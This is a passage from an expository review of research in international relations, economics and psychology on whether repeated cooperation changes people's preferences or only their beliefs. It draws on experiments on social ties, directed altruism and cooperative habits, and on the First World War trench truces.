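Moravcsik thinks constructivists have accepted their own evidence too easily. In *Bringing Constructivist Integration Theory Out of the Clouds* (2001), he points out that almost every theory predicts a match between what governments believe and what they do. When the European Union deregulated its markets, for example, many of those involved sincerely held free-market beliefs. Those beliefs may have changed policy, but new technology and markets may have changed both the beliefs and the policy, or politicians may have chosen the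 policy first and spread the beliefs to justify it.

Moravcsik raises the same problem for the constructivist Jeffrey Checkel's hypotheses about when persuasion works. One is that people are more open to persuasion by a respected member of their own group. Moravcsik replies that a calculating listener would also trust someone with similar aims or a long record of reciprocal exchanges. After twenty seasons, Jon certainly has such a record with Marit, and he may also be a respected member of her group. If he persuades her to accept a lower limit, both accounts can explain it.

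Wendt later took a more conciliatory view in *Rationalism v. Constructivism*, a 2002 chapter he wrote with James Fearon, a political scientist who works with rational-choice models. According to Taylor's 2010 summary, they regard the two approaches mainly as tools for asking different questions about the same world. For example, the United States might choose not to annex Canada because it fears the consequences or because it thinks annexation is wrong, and people often act for both kinds of reason. The approaches conflict only if rationalists add that actors never want to follow a norm for its own sake, which is a claim about people and states that evidence can count against.

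### Tests that separate the explanations

To get such evidence, a researcher has to change something about the bay that matters to one kind of actor and not to another.

| Test | What Marit's restraint would rule out | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| A known last round: Jon retires after this season | Fear that Jon will retaliate next season | Care for Jon, an internalised norm, or concern for her reputation with other owners |
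| An anonymous choice: nobody can trace the extra catch | Fear of retaliation and concern for reputation, if she trusts the secrecy | Care for Jon or an internalised norm |
| A new partner: she fishes beside a stranger for one season | Motives that concern Jon alone | A norm, a habit, goodwill towards people in general, or concern for her reputation |
| A changed price: cheating in secret earns her more | Any α too small to outweigh the larger gain | Whether she cares about Jon or follows a rule |
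| A measure of α before and after: α has risen | The possibility that she cared this much from the start | Whether cooperation caused the rise, and how long it will last |

Cheating in these tests is weaker evidence that interests have stayed the same than restraint is that they have changed. If twenty seasons had raised Marit's α from 0 to 1/5, her interests would have changed, but she would still overfish in the last season because 1/5 is below the threshold. If she now ranked the outcomes as in the assurance game, she might also overfish because she expected Jon to. Reuben and Suetens's method removes this second doubt.

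A researcher can estimate how much Marit cares about Jon by varying what she gains from cheating him. Suppose cheating in secret costs Jon 4 units and gains Marit g. If α is the weight she gives his losses relative to her own gains, she cheats once g is greater than 4α. So if she first cheats when the gain passes 2 units, her α is 1/2. The researcher can also hold her gain at 1 and reduce the harm to Jon. With an α of 1/2, she would start to cheat when his loss fell below 2 units, whereas someone following a rule against cheating would keep to it however little Jon stood to lose. This test is much less informative in open, repeated dealings, because an egoist there also responds to the size of the gain.

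Only the last test measures a change. A researcher who tested Mao and colleagues' persistent cooperators only on the last day might have concluded that the experiment gave them a motive they already had when they arrived. Some of the experiments on how people come to care for a particular partner measure α both before and after play. But a rise in α could have a cause other than cooperation. Marit and Jon, for example, may have grown fond of each other over coffee in the harbour. To rule this out, a researcher needs comparison pairs who spend as much time together without cooperating.

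### Friends, strangers and expected repayment

*Directed Altruism and Enforced Reciprocity in Social Networks* (Leider, Möbius and colleagues, 2009) combined several of these tests among Harvard undergraduates. The researchers first asked students to list their ten best friends, with small payments for friendships that both sides reported. They then used the lists to work out how many links separated any two students.

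In the first experiment, 193 students divided 50 tokens between themselves and an unnamed student from their dormitory. A few days later, 181 of them did the same with named partners, including a direct friend, a friend of a friend and students with more distant connections. Giving up a token cost the giver 10 cents and earned the partner 30 in one version, 20 and 20 in another, and 30 and 10 in a third. The students made every choice twice, once knowing that both people would learn which of the giver's choices the experimenters had paid out, and once knowing that neither would.

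The partner had no decision to make, so the giver did not need to predict one. Because the gift was secret, the giver also could not hope to be repaid later. If students secretly gave more to friends than to strangers, they presumably cared more about their friends, which Leider and colleagues call directed altruism. If revealing the choice then raised gifts to friends more than gifts to strangers, the extra increase probably came from the prospect of dealing with those friends again.

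Both care for friends and the prospect of future dealings increased giving. When a token was worth most to the partner, students secretly gave an average of 19.2 tokens to a direct friend and 12.2 to a student four links away. After adjusting for differences between givers, Leider and colleagues estimated that friendship added an amount equal to 52 per cent of the average secret gift to an unnamed student. Disclosure added a further 24 per cent for friends compared with distant students. In this setting, care for friends mattered about twice as much as the prospect of future dealings.

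The different prices help explain why disclosure mattered. If a student gives up 10 cents so that a friend gains 30, and the friend later returns a similar favour, both come out ahead. If the favour costs 30 cents and delivers 10, returning it leaves both worse off. Disclosure increased gifts to friends only when giving was efficient, as it should have if students expected repayment. If they had mainly wanted to look generous to their friends, disclosure should have increased those gifts at every price. When giving was secret, they still favoured friends, even when giving was inefficient.

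Two other results are consistent with students giving because they expected repayment. Where giving was efficient, disclosure had a larger effect between students with more friends in common, who had more relationships to lose if one of them failed to return a favour. Disclosure also tended to have less effect on third- and fourth-year students, who would soon leave the dormitory, though this difference was not always statistically significant.

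A second experiment came close to measuring α directly. Each student had $45 and stated the most she would pay for a partner to gain $30. The experimenters then drew a random price between $0 and $30, and she paid that price only if it was no higher than her limit, so she had no reason to misstate it. When choices were secret, the average limit was $12.77 for a direct friend and $7.09 for the most distant partners. Divided by the $30 gain, these limits correspond to an α of about 0.43 and 0.24. An α of 0.43 would be enough for Marit to keep the catch limit in a single secret season, but 0.24 would be slightly too low.

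Students varied widely around these averages, and a fifth would pay nothing to help an unnamed partner. The partner started with nothing, so some students may have paid because they disliked the inequality.

The experiments measured each student's generosity only after the friendships had formed, so they also could not show that friendship had made the students care. Generous students tended to have generous friends, which could mean that people choose friends like themselves or that friends grow more alike. Leider and colleagues cite preliminary evidence against the first explanation from a companion study. Students in that study expected their friends to favour them, but their expectations did not reflect how generous each friend was to people in general. Finding out whether the friendships had changed the students would require measuring the same students before and after they became friends.

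## How care for a particular partner grows

Economists at the University of Amsterdam have taken such before-and-after measurements, though with strangers who met through a computer. They were testing the idea, which Frans van Dijk and Frans van Winden published in 1997, that people come to care about or dislike a partner because of how that partner has treated them.

### The social-tie model

Van Dijk and van Winden call the weight that one person puts on another's payoff a social tie. It is the α of the earlier calculations, except that it now changes as the two people deal with each other. Bault, Fahrenfort and colleagues (2017), in *An affective social tie mechanism*, fitted a later version of the model to experimental data. In this version,

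α next round = (persistence × α now) + (impact × impulse).

The impulse is the difference between the partner's latest contribution and a reference level, the contribution that would leave the other person neither pleased nor annoyed. Persistence is the share of the old tie that survives into the next round, and impact is how strongly the latest impulse affects the tie. In the model, Marit's fondness for Jon develops as an automatic emotional response, and she decides only what to do given how fond of him she has become.

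Suppose persistence is 0.5, impact is 0.15, and Jon's restraint gives Marit an impulse of 1 every season. If she starts as an egoist, her α is 0.15 after the first season. After the second it is half of that plus another 0.15, or 0.225, and after the third it is 0.2625. It keeps rising by smaller steps towards 0.30, where the 0.15 that fades each season equals the 0.15 that Jon's restraint adds.

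By the third season her α has passed 1/4, the weight at which she would keep the limit even if she and Jon had only one season. If the impulses stop, her α halves every season, from 0.30 to 0.15 and then to 0.075, so it falls below 1/4 after one season. With a persistence of 0.9 and an impact of 0.03, her α would approach the same 0.30, but it would take eighteen seasons to pass 1/4 and would fall below it again after two seasons without impulses. In this model, cooperation changes what people want, but the change lasts only if something keeps renewing it or if persistence is very high.

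Other kinds of player are special cases, so researchers can use data to choose between them. An egoist starts with an α of 0 and has an impact of 0, so her α stays at 0 whatever Jon does. A player with a persistence of 1 and an impact of 0 keeps whatever α she started with. A player with a persistence of 0 and a positive impact responds only to the last round, much as tit for tat does. A player's α can also become negative if her partner contributes less than the reference level, and she would then give up money to hurt him.

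### What the partner's conduct is compared with

In the 1997 version, the reference level is a fraction of one's own contribution. If that fraction is 1, a partner who contributes as much as Marit gives her no impulse. After twenty seasons in which both owners kept the limit, she would be as indifferent to Jon as she was at the start, and she would warm to him only if he contributed more than she did. If the fraction is less than 1, equal contributions still produce a positive impulse.

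Bault and colleagues compared five reference levels that players might use to judge a partner's contribution. The level that best explained how people played was fixed at the amount a selfish player would contribute in a single round. The player's own contribution did worst, and the contribution the player had expected from the partner did almost as badly. If people judge a partner against selfish behaviour, equal cooperation keeps adding to the tie between them, even after both have come to expect it.

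Baurmann (2012), in *The Strength of Weak Affects*, had raised a difficulty for this answer. In a game with no known end, selfish players may also cooperate, as Marit and Jon do under grim trigger. When they do, a reference level set by what a selfish player would do is cooperation itself, so steady cooperation produces no impulse. Baurmann finds this implausible because he thinks people grow fond of those who regularly benefit them, even when everyone acts out of self-interest and nobody is surprised. He would compare a partner's conduct with having no exchange at all, and treat anything better than expected as an extra. The Amsterdam experiments cannot settle this because their players knew which round would be last, and selfish players who all reasoned backwards from it would never have cooperated.

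### Measuring care before and after 25 rounds

van Dijk, Sonnemans and van Winden (2000), in *Social Ties in a Public Good Experiment*, which a journal published in 2002, recruited 140 people, most of them economics students. Each of them first chose 32 times between two ways of allocating money to themselves and an unknown other person. In one of these choices, the options were 397 cents for oneself and 304 for the other, or 433 for oneself and 250 for the other. Someone who takes the first option gives up 36 cents so that the other gains 54, which is worthwhile if her α is above 2/3. From all 32 choices, the researchers calculated an angle. An angle of 0° means that a person cares only about her own money, and 45° means that she values the other's money equally. The tangent of the angle gives her α.

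Next, 110 of the subjects played 25 rounds of a public good game in fixed, anonymous pairs. In the simplest version, each player divided ten markers between a private account and a public one. Every marker in the public account paid 14 cents to both players. Markers in the private account paid only their owner, and each additional one paid less. Two selfish players would each put three markers in the public account and earn 121 cents a round. If both put in all ten, each earned 170. After the last round, the subjects made the 32 choices again, this time with their partner from the game as the other person. The remaining 30 subjects did a search task alone instead of playing the game, and their two sets of choices did not differ significantly.

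On average, the game made people slightly less generous. Their angle towards their partner was 3.8° lower than their angle towards a stranger had been. But people who earned more in the last five rounds became more generous towards their partner, after allowing for how generous they had been at the start. Based on van Dijk and colleagues' estimates, five rounds of full cooperation rather than five selfish ones would raise the angle by about 7°, or an α of roughly 0.12.

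Some players may have reacted mainly to the end of the game, when contributions fell sharply. In the 12 cases where only the partner cut back or played selfishly in the last round, the player's angle fell by 8° on average. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment with 54 new students. They announced 32 rounds but stopped the game without warning after the 25th and had the players repeat the allocation choices. Success again raised generosity, and the same comparison gives a difference of about 12°, or an α of roughly 0.2.

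Part of that difference reflects disappointment with selfish partners rather than new affection for cooperative ones. For someone who began with an α of 0, the estimates from the two experiments imply a slightly negative α after five selfish rounds and an α of only about 0.04 to 0.14 after five fully cooperative ones. That is too little to make Marit keep the limit in a single season. The researchers also did not randomly assign which pairs would do well. A player who was starting to like her partner may have contributed more, which would encourage the partner to do the same and raise both their earnings.

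The same team found a similar pattern in groups of four. In *Group Formation in a Public Good Experiment* (Sonnemans, van Dijk and van Winden, 2000), 56 people each played with the same three others and then allocated money to each of them separately. Players were more generous to a fellow member than they had been to a stranger before the game in 25 per cent of cases, less generous in 29 per cent, and about as generous in the rest. They were more generous to members who had contributed more. A general change of mood would not explain why players treated one member of a group better than another.

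### The objection that only beliefs changed

Van Winden claimed that these changes come mainly from feelings, and that beliefs may change as a result. He argued for the model in a 2012 article, *Affective social ties*. Greiff (2013) replied in *Affective Social Ties without the Need to Belong?* that the experiments do not clearly support it.

His objection concerns the second set of allocation choices. Both partners made them at the same time, and each received the money she had allocated to herself plus whatever the other had allocated to her. Suppose each can take 500 cents for herself and give nothing, or give both people 354. This choice was supposed to measure care, but it is a prisoner's dilemma. Each partner ends up with 708 cents if both choose the fair option and 500 if both choose the selfish one, while a selfish player with a fair partner gets 854 and leaves the partner with 354.

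Many people, whom Greiff calls conditional cooperators, are willing to cooperate even in a game played once if they expect the other person to. If such a person values mutual fairness at an extra 146 cents or more, she will choose the fair option when she expects her partner to. At first she knows nothing about her partner, so she may play safe. After 25 good rounds, she expects fairness and offers it. Her choices have become more generous, but only her belief about her partner has changed.

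Van Dijk and colleagues had ruled out a different explanation, that players were generous in the hope of repayment, because nobody learned what their partner had allocated until the experiment was over. But Greiff's conditional cooperator wants to be fair to someone who is being fair to her, not to be repaid, and she already wanted this before the experiment.

Greiff proposed letting only one member of each pair make the allocation choices. The other member would have nothing to decide, so beliefs about their choices could not matter. Leider and colleagues had used this arrangement with friends, but had no measurement from before the friendships began. Another option is to ask people about their beliefs. *Explaining Cooperative Behavior in Public Goods Games* (2019) did this, measuring social preferences and beliefs separately at several points in one experiment. Bault and colleagues, writing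 four years after Greiff, do not discuss his objection.

In an experiment by Malmendier and Schmidt, people who had received a gift favoured the giver in a later decision, even when this left a third person worse off. The recipients moved last in a game played only once, so they did not have to guess what the giver would do next. But they may have felt obliged to return a favour, which is different from caring how the giver fares.

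Greiff also thinks the model leaves out that friends care how money passes between them. If Marit cares only about Jon's income, she should be equally happy for him to receive her money as a gift, through a tax or by stealing it from her. A friend would rather give it, because giving it shows him that she cares. On this view, partners also come to want to keep the relationship itself, and a single α does not represent that wish.

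### What 29 rounds of play reveal

Bault and colleagues instead estimated ties from the contributions themselves. They put 56 students into fixed, anonymous pairs for 29 rounds of a similar game with 12 markers. A selfish player would contribute 3, and the pair would earn the most if both contributed 10. The average contribution was 6.3.

Bault and colleagues estimated a persistence of 0.51 and an impact of 0.079 for every marker above 3. A partner who contributes two markers more than a selfish player would therefore has an effect close to the worked example above. A partner who always contributes 10 would eventually raise α to about 1.1, slightly more than a player's concern for herself. The estimates were almost the same for the 52 players with equal endowments in van Dijk and colleagues' first experiment. In the groups of four, impact was higher and persistence was 0.18, which was too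 imprecise to distinguish from zero. Bault and colleagues calculate that even in pairs an impulse matters for only about four rounds.

The model explained the contributions better than one in which each player's α stayed fixed. It also did better than a model in which people dislike unequal earnings, which fitted the data only if players would give up more than a dollar to reduce their own lead by a dollar. Some players still had a motive other than future gain in the last round, when the average contribution was 5.3 and only 39 per cent of players gave the selfish amount of 3. Some of those who gave more may have been generous from the start.

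Bault and colleagues also estimated how many players looked ahead. In their model, a forward-looking player contributes more now because she expects her partner to move towards her contribution in the next round. Their main method classified 19 of the 56 players as forward-looking. Other statistical criteria gave numbers from 20 to 29, and 29 is just over half, so their conclusion that only a minority looks ahead depends partly on the criterion. It also fits poorly with Reuben and Suetens's finding that most cooperation was strategic. One possible reason is that players in the model plan only one round ahead. An egoist who rewards good partners to keep them cooperating for the whole game would also respond to past contributions, and the model could misclassify her strategy as affection.

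A larger difficulty is that Marit could use the same equation to work out how reliable Jon is. Bault and colleagues show that it has the same form as a standard rule for learning from noisy evidence, in which someone combines her old estimate with the latest observation. They answer that in their model, the result becomes a weight on the partner's payoff, and so changes what the player wants. That is an assumption about what the number represents, and a good fit to the contributions does not prove it.

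The experiment with groups of four measured care directly as well as contributions, so it allows a rough check of whether care explains the contributions. Before the interruption, contributions had levelled off at around seven of the ten markers. The seventh marker earned 7 points for each of the four members but reduced its owner's private earnings by 14. A member who thinks only about the current round and cares equally about the other three contributes it if 7 + 21α is at least 14, which requires an α of at least 1/3. The average angle in the allocation choices was 11.2°, which corresponds to an α of about 0.2, compared with 13.4° towards strangers before the game. Care alone seems too weak to explain what these groups contributed. Looking ahead or a wish to match the others may explain the rest.

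In a companion study from 2015, which Bault and colleagues summarise, researchers looked for the tie in the brain. One member of each pair had played the game in a scanner. The researchers used the model to estimate that player's α in every round and looked for brain activity that rose and fell with it. They found it in the posterior superior temporal sulcus, which earlier research had linked both to recognising friends and cooperative partners and to working out other people's intentions. Activity there was also connected with activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, which varied with how much the player decided to contribute. The scans suggest that the brain keeps some running record of how the partner has behaved. But because the first region is also involved in judging intentions, that record could equally be a belief about the partner or a feeling for him.

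### When earlier attitudes stop mattering

If experience with particular partners replaces a person's general attitude to strangers, that attitude should predict her behaviour less and less as she gets to know them. Bouman and Dijkstra (2025), in *Social value orientation and learning in repeated step-level public goods games*, measured how 120 people valued their own and others' payoffs, then put them into groups of five for six rounds of a game in which the group received the shared benefit only if contributions reached a set threshold. People's attitudes predicted what they did at the start, but the relationship virtually disappeared after the first round.

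Van Dijk and colleagues' results are mixed on whether a player's attitude to strangers predicts her contributions less well as the game goes on. In their first experiment, the correlation between the two fell from 0.30 over the first five rounds to 0.19 over the whole game, and the second figure was not statistically significant. In their second experiment, it barely fell, from 0.42 to 0.40.

Bouman and Dijkstra attribute the change they found to learning, which can happen without new ties forming. In a step-level game, a contribution is useful only if the others give enough for the group to reach the threshold. After one round, a generous person may see that her money would be wasted, while a selfish person may see that hers would secure the benefit. Both then act on what they have learned about the group, so their earlier attitudes no longer predict what they do, even if those attitudes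 have not changed.

### Feelings for the partnership

The sociologists Edward Lawler and Jeongkoo Yoon studied a different route from exchange to attachment. In their 1990s experiments, people bargained with each other repeatedly for their own gain. Pairs who reached agreement more often reported more pleasure and interest, and came to see themselves more as a unit. They were also more inclined to stay together when they had other options, to give each other small gifts and to risk money in a joint venture. Baurmann cites this research as evidence that ordinary, self-interested exchange can create good feeling even between anonymous strangers.

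In the Amsterdam model, Marit would come to value Jon's profit because he has treated her well. In Lawler and Yoon's account, the two would enjoy succeeding together and attach some of that feeling to the partnership. This attachment is closer to a collective identity, and it doesn't require either of them to treat the other better than expected. It could therefore explain how affection grows during twenty uneventful seasons, which the Amsterdam model cannot do if people judge their partners' conduct against their own.

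The experiments are better evidence for the feelings than for a change in interests. People may stay with a familiar partner because they know what to expect from him, and may join him in a risky venture because they trust him. Even a gift can be a way to keep a profitable relationship going, unless someone gives it in secret or after the last exchange.

### Truces between the trenches

Axelrod thought something like a social tie had formed between enemies in the First World War. On the Western Front, the same units often faced each other for weeks, and in many sectors they reached an unspoken understanding. Gunners shelled the same place at the same time each day so the men opposite could keep clear. Each side let the other bring up its rations as long as its own got through. If one side broke the arrangement, the other fired back, sometimes at two or three times the rate.

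Axelrod told this story in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), relying largely on the research of the sociologist Tony Ashworth. Self-interest is enough to explain most of it, since the soldiers expected to face each other again the next day. But Axelrod also claimed that restraint made the soldiers care about each other's welfare, and that cooperating altered their payoffs, so that they valued mutual restraint more. His most striking evidence is a British officer's recollection of a day when German shells landed while men from both sides were standing in the open. A German soldier climbed up and shouted that his side was very sorry, hoped that no one was hurt and blamed the Prussian artillery. Axelrod took this as a sign of moral regret, and not only an attempt to prevent retaliation.

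The soldier may well have cared about the British, but he also had a selfish reason to tell them that somebody else was responsible, since he was one of the men they would have shot at in reply. The story comes from a memoir, and nobody could measure how much he cared about the British before or after the truce. If he did care, the cause may have been the cold, mud and danger that both sides shared. Testing that would require a comparison with an equally miserable pair of units that kept fighting.

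Axelrod's account also suggests that the truces owed much to beliefs. Units left the front line regularly, and the departing men told their replacements what understanding they had with the enemy. The newcomers could then keep the peace with soldiers they had never met. The departing men could pass on in one sentence the belief that the enemy would hold their fire if left alone, but not any affection that weeks of good treatment had built.

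The statistician Andrew Gelman (2008), in *Methodology as ideology*, questioned whether the soldiers had been in a prisoner's dilemma at all. A soldier who fires gives away his position and draws return fire, while his one shot does almost nothing to win the war. If holding fire was safer even on a single day, soldiers didn't need to expect to meet the enemy again, or care about him, to choose it. Axelrod would reply that weakening the enemy did have some value, since a unit might later have to fight a major battle in the same place. It is hard to know how much weight ordinary soldiers gave to that, and it probably varied. Ashworth found that some elite units had little interest in truces and kept fighting.

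The truces broke down when headquarters began ordering frequent raids on enemy trenches. Commanders could not easily tell whether men were shooting to miss, but a raiding party had to bring back prisoners or casualties as evidence that it had fought. The breakdown does not prove that the soldiers had remained egoists, because a man who put some weight on an enemy's life could still join a raid if refusing meant a court martial. Axelrod added that the raids led to a desire for revenge that went beyond calculated retaliation. The tie model would predict this, because hostile treatment can make α negative. But men who had just lost friends in a raid could want revenge whether or not they had ever grown fond of the enemy.

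## How cooperative habits become norms applied to strangers

If Jon sold his boat to a stranger and Marit still kept to the limit, even when nobody could catch her, her fondness for Jon could not be the reason. She might have come to think that decent owners keep to limits, or she might simply be used to keeping them.

### What happens when nobody is watching

In *Compliance, Identification, and Internalization* (1958), the social psychologist Herbert Kelman distinguished three ways of accepting a rule. Marit complies if she keeps the limit to earn a reward or avoid a punishment from someone who can observe her. She identifies if she keeps it because it belongs to a relationship or role she values, such as being a good member of the fishers' association. She internalises the rule if she keeps it because it fits her own values.

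If Marit only complies with the catch limit, she will overfish once the inspectors go home. If she identifies with the association, she will keep to the limit without inspectors, but only while her membership matters to her. If she has internalised the limit, she will keep to it even in a bay where nobody knows her.

Kelman's idea of internalisation is broader than the one used so far, because it includes adopting a rule as a good solution to a problem. Kelman could say that Marit had internalised the limit after hearing the biologist's warning about next year's fish, even though only her beliefs had changed.

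Kelman tested his scheme in 1954, shortly before the US Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools. Black first-year college students heard a recorded interview whose guest argued for keeping some colleges all-Black. For some students the guest was a man who controlled money for such colleges, and for others he was a prominent student leader or an expert historian. The students filled in one questionnaire that they thought the guest would see, an anonymous one straight afterwards, and another anonymous one a week or two later. Agreement with the man who controlled the money dropped as soon as the answers were anonymous. Agreement with the student leader didn't drop until the last questionnaire, and agreement with the historian held throughout. These results fit Kelman's predictions, but stating an opinion requires much less sacrifice than giving up a catch.

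Experiments with money give less clear evidence. Lefebvre and Stenger (2020), in *Short- & long-term effects of monetary and non-monetary incentives to cooperate*, introduced rewards or sanctions into a public good game and later withdrew them. Monetary sanctions produced the highest contributions while they lasted. Contributions did not fall back at once when the incentives ended, which suggests that players had not merely been complying, and they held up better after rewards than after sanctions. But this persistence could come from beliefs rather than changed preferences, because a player who has watched others contribute may go on expecting them to.

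### A rule of thumb for dealing with people

The psychologist David Rand and his colleagues explain kindness to strangers with their social heuristics hypothesis. According to the hypothesis, people turn behavior that usually benefits them into a heuristic, or rule of thumb, which they then apply automatically, even in unusual situations where it does not. They can override it by stopping to think, but this takes time and effort.

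Cooperating by default can therefore benefit even an egoist. Suppose Marit knows that in one encounter out of twenty she could gain 1 unit by cheating, because she will never see that person again, and that in the other nineteen she would lose more by cheating than she gained. If she examined every encounter to find the exception, she would gain an average of 1/20 of a unit each time. If the effort of checking outweighs that gain, she does better to cooperate with everyone and miss the occasional chance to profit from cheating.

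In this example her interests have not changed. Her kindness to the stranger is a small mistake by her own standards, which she would correct if she noticed it. But Rand and his colleagues also use the hypothesis to explain how people internalise norms. Someone who has internalised a norm of cooperation would still want to follow it after noticing that she could get away with cheating.

### Long games, short games and then strangers

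In *Habits of Virtue* (2016), Peysakhovich and Rand tried to create such habits in less than twenty minutes. In their first experiment, 96 people at a Harvard laboratory played repeated prisoner's dilemmas, with a new partner for each game. In three of the six sessions, δ was 7/8 and the payoffs were Marit and Jon's. In the other three, δ was 1/8 and a lone defector earned 6 instead of 5. Egoists could sustain cooperation in the long games but not in the short ones, where the larger reward for cheating also raised the threshold for δ from 1/4 to 2/5. Both groups played about fifty rounds, over 10 long games or 45 short ones. Players cooperated about 71 per cent of the time in the long games and 15 per cent in the short ones.

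Since cooperation pays, players of the long games would normally have finished richer and might have given more away for that reason. To prevent this, Peysakhovich and Rand started them with 40 units and the other group with 150. The long-game players finished this stage with 206 units on average, slightly less than the other group's 231.

Everyone then played four games once each, with partners whose earlier behaviour they did not know. They received no results between decisions.

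| Decision | After short games | After long games |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator game: share of 100 units given to a passive recipient | 9.5% | 22.7% |
| Public good game: share of 100 units contributed in a group of four | 26.2% | 39.5% |
| Trust game, second mover: share returned after the first mover's money has tripled | 22.1% | 33.7% |
| Trust game, first mover: people who handed over their 50 units | 46.2% | 54.6% |
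| Ultimatum game: share of 100 units offered to someone who could reject the split, leaving both with nothing | 35.0% | 38.3% |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one for first movers in the trust game. The effect was smallest in the ultimatum game, where even a selfish player has reason to make a decent offer.

The dictator game is the most useful of these for separating interests from beliefs. People who had played short games expected less of others. As first movers in the trust game, they predicted that second movers would return 33 units, while people who had played long games predicted 48. These lower expectations could explain a low contribution to a public good, but they cannot directly explain a small gift in the dictator game, because the recipient has no decision to make.

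The first stage might have changed what subjects believed about their recipients. Some people want to help only those they think are kind, and subjects knew that their recipient had also been through the first stage. After fifty rounds of mostly defection, a subject might have decided that the people in the room were selfish and deserved nothing. To test this, Peysakhovich and Rand had 237 Americans play four repeated games online, against partners who either all used tit for tat or all defected every time. The subjects then divided 80 cents with someone who had played no part in those games. They gave away 27.4 per cent after meeting cooperative partners and 16.5 per cent after meeting defectors.

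This arrangement also meets Greiff's objection to the Amsterdam experiments, since the recipient decides nothing. But people who have just played with four partners who never cooperated may be too annoyed to be generous, whether or not their habits or values have changed. In the laboratory, Peysakhovich and Rand found little difference in mood between the two groups, though they asked only after the one-off games. They also acknowledge that they cannot completely rule out beliefs about the recipient's character as an explanation.

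Everyone in these experiments played long or short games before the one-off games, so it is unclear whether long games made people kinder or short games made them meaner. A later experiment at the Kellogg School of Management measured giving before and after repeated play. Its 168 participants played a set of long games and a set of short ones, in either order. They gave about 25 of 100 units in a dictator game beforehand and about 19 afterwards, whichever set they had played last. The researchers suggest that defection in the short games may have affected people more than cooperation in the long ones. People may also give less the second time. Cooperation in these long games reached only about 55 per cent, which may have been too little to form a habit.

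### A new want or an old habit

Peysakhovich and Rand interpret their results as a change in preferences, but their measure of reflection provides some evidence against this. After the games, subjects answered three short puzzles, each with a wrong answer that comes easily to mind. In one, a patch of mould doubles every day and covers a loaf in twelve days, and the question is when it covered half. Many people answer six, but the correct answer is eleven.

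Among the 65 people who got at least one puzzle wrong, those who had played long games transferred about 16 percentage points more of their money across the five decisions. Among the 31 who got all three right, those who had played long games transferred about 3 points less, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. If twenty minutes of cooperation had given people a new concern for strangers, that concern should have persisted even after they thought carefully and realized that a stranger could not retaliate. The result instead fits a default of cooperating that reflective people notice and override.

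The reflective subjects still gave money away. According to the regression estimates, they transferred an average of about 36 per cent after short games and 33 per cent after long ones, while the less reflective transferred 25 and 41 per cent. Reflection seems to have removed the influence of recent experience without removing generosity, which does not fit well with the idea that people who think harder will see that keeping the money is best. Reflective people may have had firmer values before they arrived. The comparison cannot show what reflection itself does, because nobody assigned people to be reflective, and 31 subjects is a small sample.

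The second experiment, with 122 new subjects, tested whether people would also pay to punish selfishness. Marit might spend money to punish a stranger who breaks the limit if she thinks breaking it is wrong, but she has no reason to if she keeps it only out of habit. After about forty rounds of long or short games, subjects watched others divide money or play a prisoner's dilemma, and could spend their own money to reduce a player's earnings. Those who had played long games spent about a quarter more on punishing the most selfish choices and less on punishing fair ones. As before, the effect appeared only among less reflective subjects.

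Peysakhovich and Rand concluded that the long games instilled a norm and not just a habit of giving. They also had subjects rate how socially inappropriate each choice was, which measures a norm more directly. Subjects who had played long games judged selfishness somewhat more harshly, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### When an authority does the punishing

A larger experiment led Rand to the opposite conclusion about norms. Stagnaro, Arechar and Rand, in *From good institutions to good norms* (2017), had 516 people play a repeated public good game with or without a central authority that punished low contributions. Those who played under the authority gave more in a later dictator game. They did not spend significantly more on punishing selfishness towards a third person, except to the extent that people who gave more also punished more.

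Stagnaro and colleagues take this as evidence for a habit. The authority had taught people to contribute by rewarding them for it, but had not rewarded them for punishing anyone. If the players had learned that selfishness was wrong, they should have become more willing to punish it. But people who have just watched an authority deal with offenders may condemn selfishness and still see punishment as somebody else's job. Marit, for example, could disapprove of poachers but leave them to the coastguard.

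In the same paper, the researchers also looked for the pattern in daily life. Among 707 Americans online, people with more confidence in the police and courts gave slightly more in a dictator game, and the researchers found the same relationship in a second sample of 1,705. People with more confidence in these institutions were no more willing to punish. The correlation with giving was weak, at about 0.08 in the first sample, and it does not show that good institutions made anyone generous. Trusting people may be more likely both to give to strangers and to have confidence in the courts.

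Engl, Riedl and Weber (2021) tested the effects of a minimum contribution rule, measuring preferences and beliefs separately. People played two public good games at the same time, and in some cases the rule applied to only one of them. It raised contributions in the other game as well, mainly because people gave larger amounts and much less because new people began to contribute. According to the American Economic Association's summary of the study, the rule had this effect because people developed both a stronger preference for cooperating and a stronger belief that others would cooperate. They did not become more trusting in later trust games. A mandatory rule can therefore change behavior where it does not apply, and part of that effect seems to come from a change in what people want.

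### How quickly the habit wears off

A norm that someone has internalised should survive a few encounters in which following it costs them money. In some sessions at Kellogg, researchers cut the probability of another round (δ) from 7/8 to 1/8 halfway through, so that cooperation stopped paying even though the payoffs in each round stayed the same. Cooperation fell only from 48 to 40 per cent in the first round after the change, but it then declined quickly as people gained experience of the short games. When δ rose instead, cooperation jumped immediately from 18 to 55 per cent.

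Cooperation declined slowly at first, which looks like a habit carried over from the long games. But people who began with the short games also cooperated a good deal at first. The researchers suggest that these people brought a habit from daily life, where they usually do meet others again. Another explanation is that people need several rounds to learn a new game. People who had played the long games first eventually cooperated less in the short games than people who began with the short ones. The change in δ may have made it more obvious to them that cooperation was no longer in their interest.

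Chang (2024), in *Spillover Effects in Infinitely Repeated Games*, reports a longer-lasting effect. In her experiment, people who had first played repeated prisoner's dilemmas that supported cooperation also cooperated more in later ones where it was difficult to sustain, and the difference persisted. Cooperation was still possible in those later games, whereas at Kellogg egoists could not sustain it once δ had fallen to 1/8, so anyone who kept trying lost money.

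Peysakhovich and Rand had expected that even a short-lived habit could have lasting effects where both cooperation and conflict are equilibria. If habit leads Marit and a new neighbour to start by keeping the limit, self-interest can sustain their cooperation even after the habit fades. Peysakhovich and Rand also point out that most people live under the same institutions every day, and that these institutions keep renewing the habit.

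### Deciding in a hurry

If cooperation is a default that people override by thinking, they should cooperate more when they have no time to think. In *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed* (2012), Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak reported that people contributed more to a public good if they had to decide within ten seconds than if they had to wait at least that long.

Other laboratories soon reported no effect, and 21 laboratories then repeated one of the original experiments using a plan agreed in advance. *Registered Replication Report* (Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues, 2017) presents the combined results. People under time pressure contributed 0.37 percentage points less than people who had to wait, which is practically no difference. In the original data, the same calculation shows that people under time pressure contributed 8.6 points more.

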